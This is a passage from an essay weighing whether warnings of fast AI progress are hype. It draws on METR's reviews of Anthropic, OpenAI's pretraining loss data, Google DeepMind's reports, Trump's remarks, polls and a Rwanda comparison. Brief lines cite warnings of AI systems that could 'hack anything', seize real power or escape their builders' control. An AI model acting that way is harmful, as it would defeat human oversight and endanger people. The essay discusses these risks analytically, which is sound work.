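Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". So rivalry between the companies has also kept the public from testing whether their warnings are hype.

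In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before they answer. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may have mastered the same training method a year later. This would also help explain why the figure for all developers is lower. The explanation is plausible given the public data, but METR had seen private data when it judged that AI was the main cause.

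Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up its research does not fit well with the claim that such warnings are hype. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have published the higher figure, but Anthropic also had a reason to stay below two, because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though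 it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### A record of OpenAI's training

In November OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of models released since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

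The independent analysis relies on OpenAI's data. OpenAI chose what to measure and took the test text from its own code, so the result might differ for other writing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing the record gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong offers a more ordinary explanation for the steep fall (gw, 2026). The commenter says OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, the fall was steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should soon flatten, though only later models can show whether it does.

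Loss is also an imperfect measure of a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December that tried to explain why the loss broke its trend when two broader measures of capability did not. The note suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which the loss does not measure.

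### The laboratory that saw no speed-up

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

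In October, Google could have told investors that its AI was building itself, but it told them the opposite. This counts against the idea that AI companies always exaggerate. It also counts against those who warn of rapid progress, because a leading laboratory had looked for the acceleration they fear and not found it. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's senior executives, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Perhaps something changed within weeks, or he was speaking more loosely in an interview. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with figures.

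In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that tests overstate AI's abilities. He compares the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time with the length predicted from its test scores. The prediction is 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Real work is messier than a test. Naam also finds that OpenAI's task length grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected.

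AI progress has probably sped up at Anthropic and perhaps at OpenAI. AI is probably part of the reason, but how large a part is disputed. That is enough to reject the claim that there is no evidence, but it does not support a 10 percent chance of extinction, because none of these measurements concerns what a much more capable system would do. Marcus's question about how everyone would die is still open.

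### When rivalry becomes the reason not to stop

Someone can accept all this evidence and still think nobody should slow down. The article in 虎嗅网 describes OpenAI and Anthropic as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If either slows down alone, the other overtakes it. Five large technology companies put more than a trillion dollars into AI infrastructure in 2025 and 2026, and the American economy has come to depend on that spending.

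President Donald Trump described warnings about AI both as hype and as a matter of ordinary competition that autumn. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

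The president continued to oppose strict rules, but in about seven weeks his reason changed from hype to competition with China. The rationalization hypothesis predicts that a government that loses one reason for inaction will find another. But a few public remarks are weak evidence, and during those weeks the president took some steps that would have been unnecessary if he still thought the danger was a hoax.

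After a summit in September, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The meetings show that rivals can discuss a shared danger, but nothing either government announced would slow AI down.

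The argument that losing the race is dangerous does not depend on greed, and the warnings strengthen it. Coxon expects systems that can "hack anything" and acquire real power. If he is right, a government with such a system could break into the power grids and military systems of a rival without one. A country that slowed down alone would somewhat reduce the shared danger but put itself in new danger. The same reasoning applies to companies. If only the careful ones stop, the careless ones will still build superintelligence.

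Suppose that when either of two sides races, it gains an advantage X compared with not racing, and adds a probability q to the chance of a disaster in which each side would lose D. A side that considers only its own interests should race if X is greater than q × D. In an invented example, q is 4 percent and D is 1,000, so each side that races adds an expected loss of 40 to both. If X is 50, both sides race, neither gets ahead, and each has an expected loss of 80. If X is 30, neither should race even if the other does. The competition frame makes X look larger, and the hype frame makes q × D look smaller, so a person who believes both has two reasons to go faster.

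The argument for racing also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Hubinger says his own company does not yet know how to do this. If the winner cannot control its system, winning protects nobody, and the harm from losing matters much less than the number of competitors.

Some of the companies in the AI race are trying to change its rules. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published its loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He also explained that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, because a laboratory could stay within it while getting more out of reinforcement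 learning, which is how o3 outdid GPT-4o. Ordinary competitors do not share data in order to slow down together, but no company had yet bound itself to stop. The headline of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report on the METR assessment, fits Anthropic's position quite well, since its own chief executive had made one of the calls for a slowdown.

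### A public that mostly believes the warnings

AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A 32-country Ipsos survey that year found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

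People can say they are somewhat concerned without giving anything up, and neither poll measured what they would give up to slow AI down. Still, calling the warnings hype has clearly not persuaded most Americans that there is nothing to worry about. They have heard the warnings and the rebuttals together, and in the Syrian experiment rival accounts tended to cancel each other out. If the warnings are advertising, they have also done little to make the public like AI.

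The argument that misleading descriptions work by keeping voters quiet fits AI poorly. Few Americans were demanding action on Rwanda in April 1994, whereas a majority now want AI to develop more slowly, and their government still opposes strong regulation. If a description is helping the government oppose it, that description is more likely to be "competition" than "hype", because competition can justify speed even to people who are afraid of AI.

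### How far Bosnia and Rwanda resemble this

In the 1990s, talk of ancient hatreds made action seem less likely to work, and talk of shared guilt made it seem less worthwhile. Describing warnings of rapid AI progress as hype or ordinary competition can have the same effects. If the danger is mostly hype, preventing it has little value, and if everyone is racing, one country's restraint is unlikely to help. The claim that all competitors behave alike also resembles talk of shared guilt, since it leaves no reason to ask which developers take more care.

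Each of these descriptions is also partly true. Some companies do gain from frightening people, but the danger could still be real, just as the genocide in Rwanda took place during a real civil war.

The Rwanda and AI cases differ more in who gave the warnings than in how others framed the danger. Médecins Sans Frontières had no financial interest in what its staff told Security Council members about Rwanda, whereas Anthropic's employees hold shares in a company that builds the technology they are warning about. The closest match to the AI companies is the RPF, which called the killing genocide while it was fighting a war against the people responsible. Diplomats had good reason to distrust the RPF, but its claim was correct, and they could have checked it with relief workers and their own peacekeepers. People who distrust the AI companies can likewise check their claims with METR and with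 scientists who have left the industry, but only as far as the companies let them see the evidence.

The biggest difference is that the killing in Rwanda was already happening, while an extinction caused by AI can't be observed in advance. An observer in Kigali could see who was at the roadblocks and whose names were on the lists, and could use those facts to tell a massacre from a war within days. Faster AI research can be observed, but it is only the first step in the argument behind the warning, and people who agree on the speed can reasonably disagree about where it leads. The warning about AI is closer to the informant's report that Dallaire cabled to New York in January 1994, or to the 2023 forecast for El Fasher, though both of those concerned a kind of crime that had happened many times before.

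Choosing these cases for comparison also favours the people giving the warnings, because the warnings about Rwanda turned out to be correct. Iraq in 2003 would suggest the opposite lesson, because governments with their own reasons for war warned of weapons that did not exist, and the people who called the threat exaggerated were right. Bosnia and Rwanda can show why a description should be tested, but not whether the AI warnings are correct. Officials there settled on a description early and were slow to ask what would show it was wrong. People who call the AI warnings hype could say now how fast progress would have to be to change their minds, and people who give a 10 percent chance of extinction could say what would lower their estimate.
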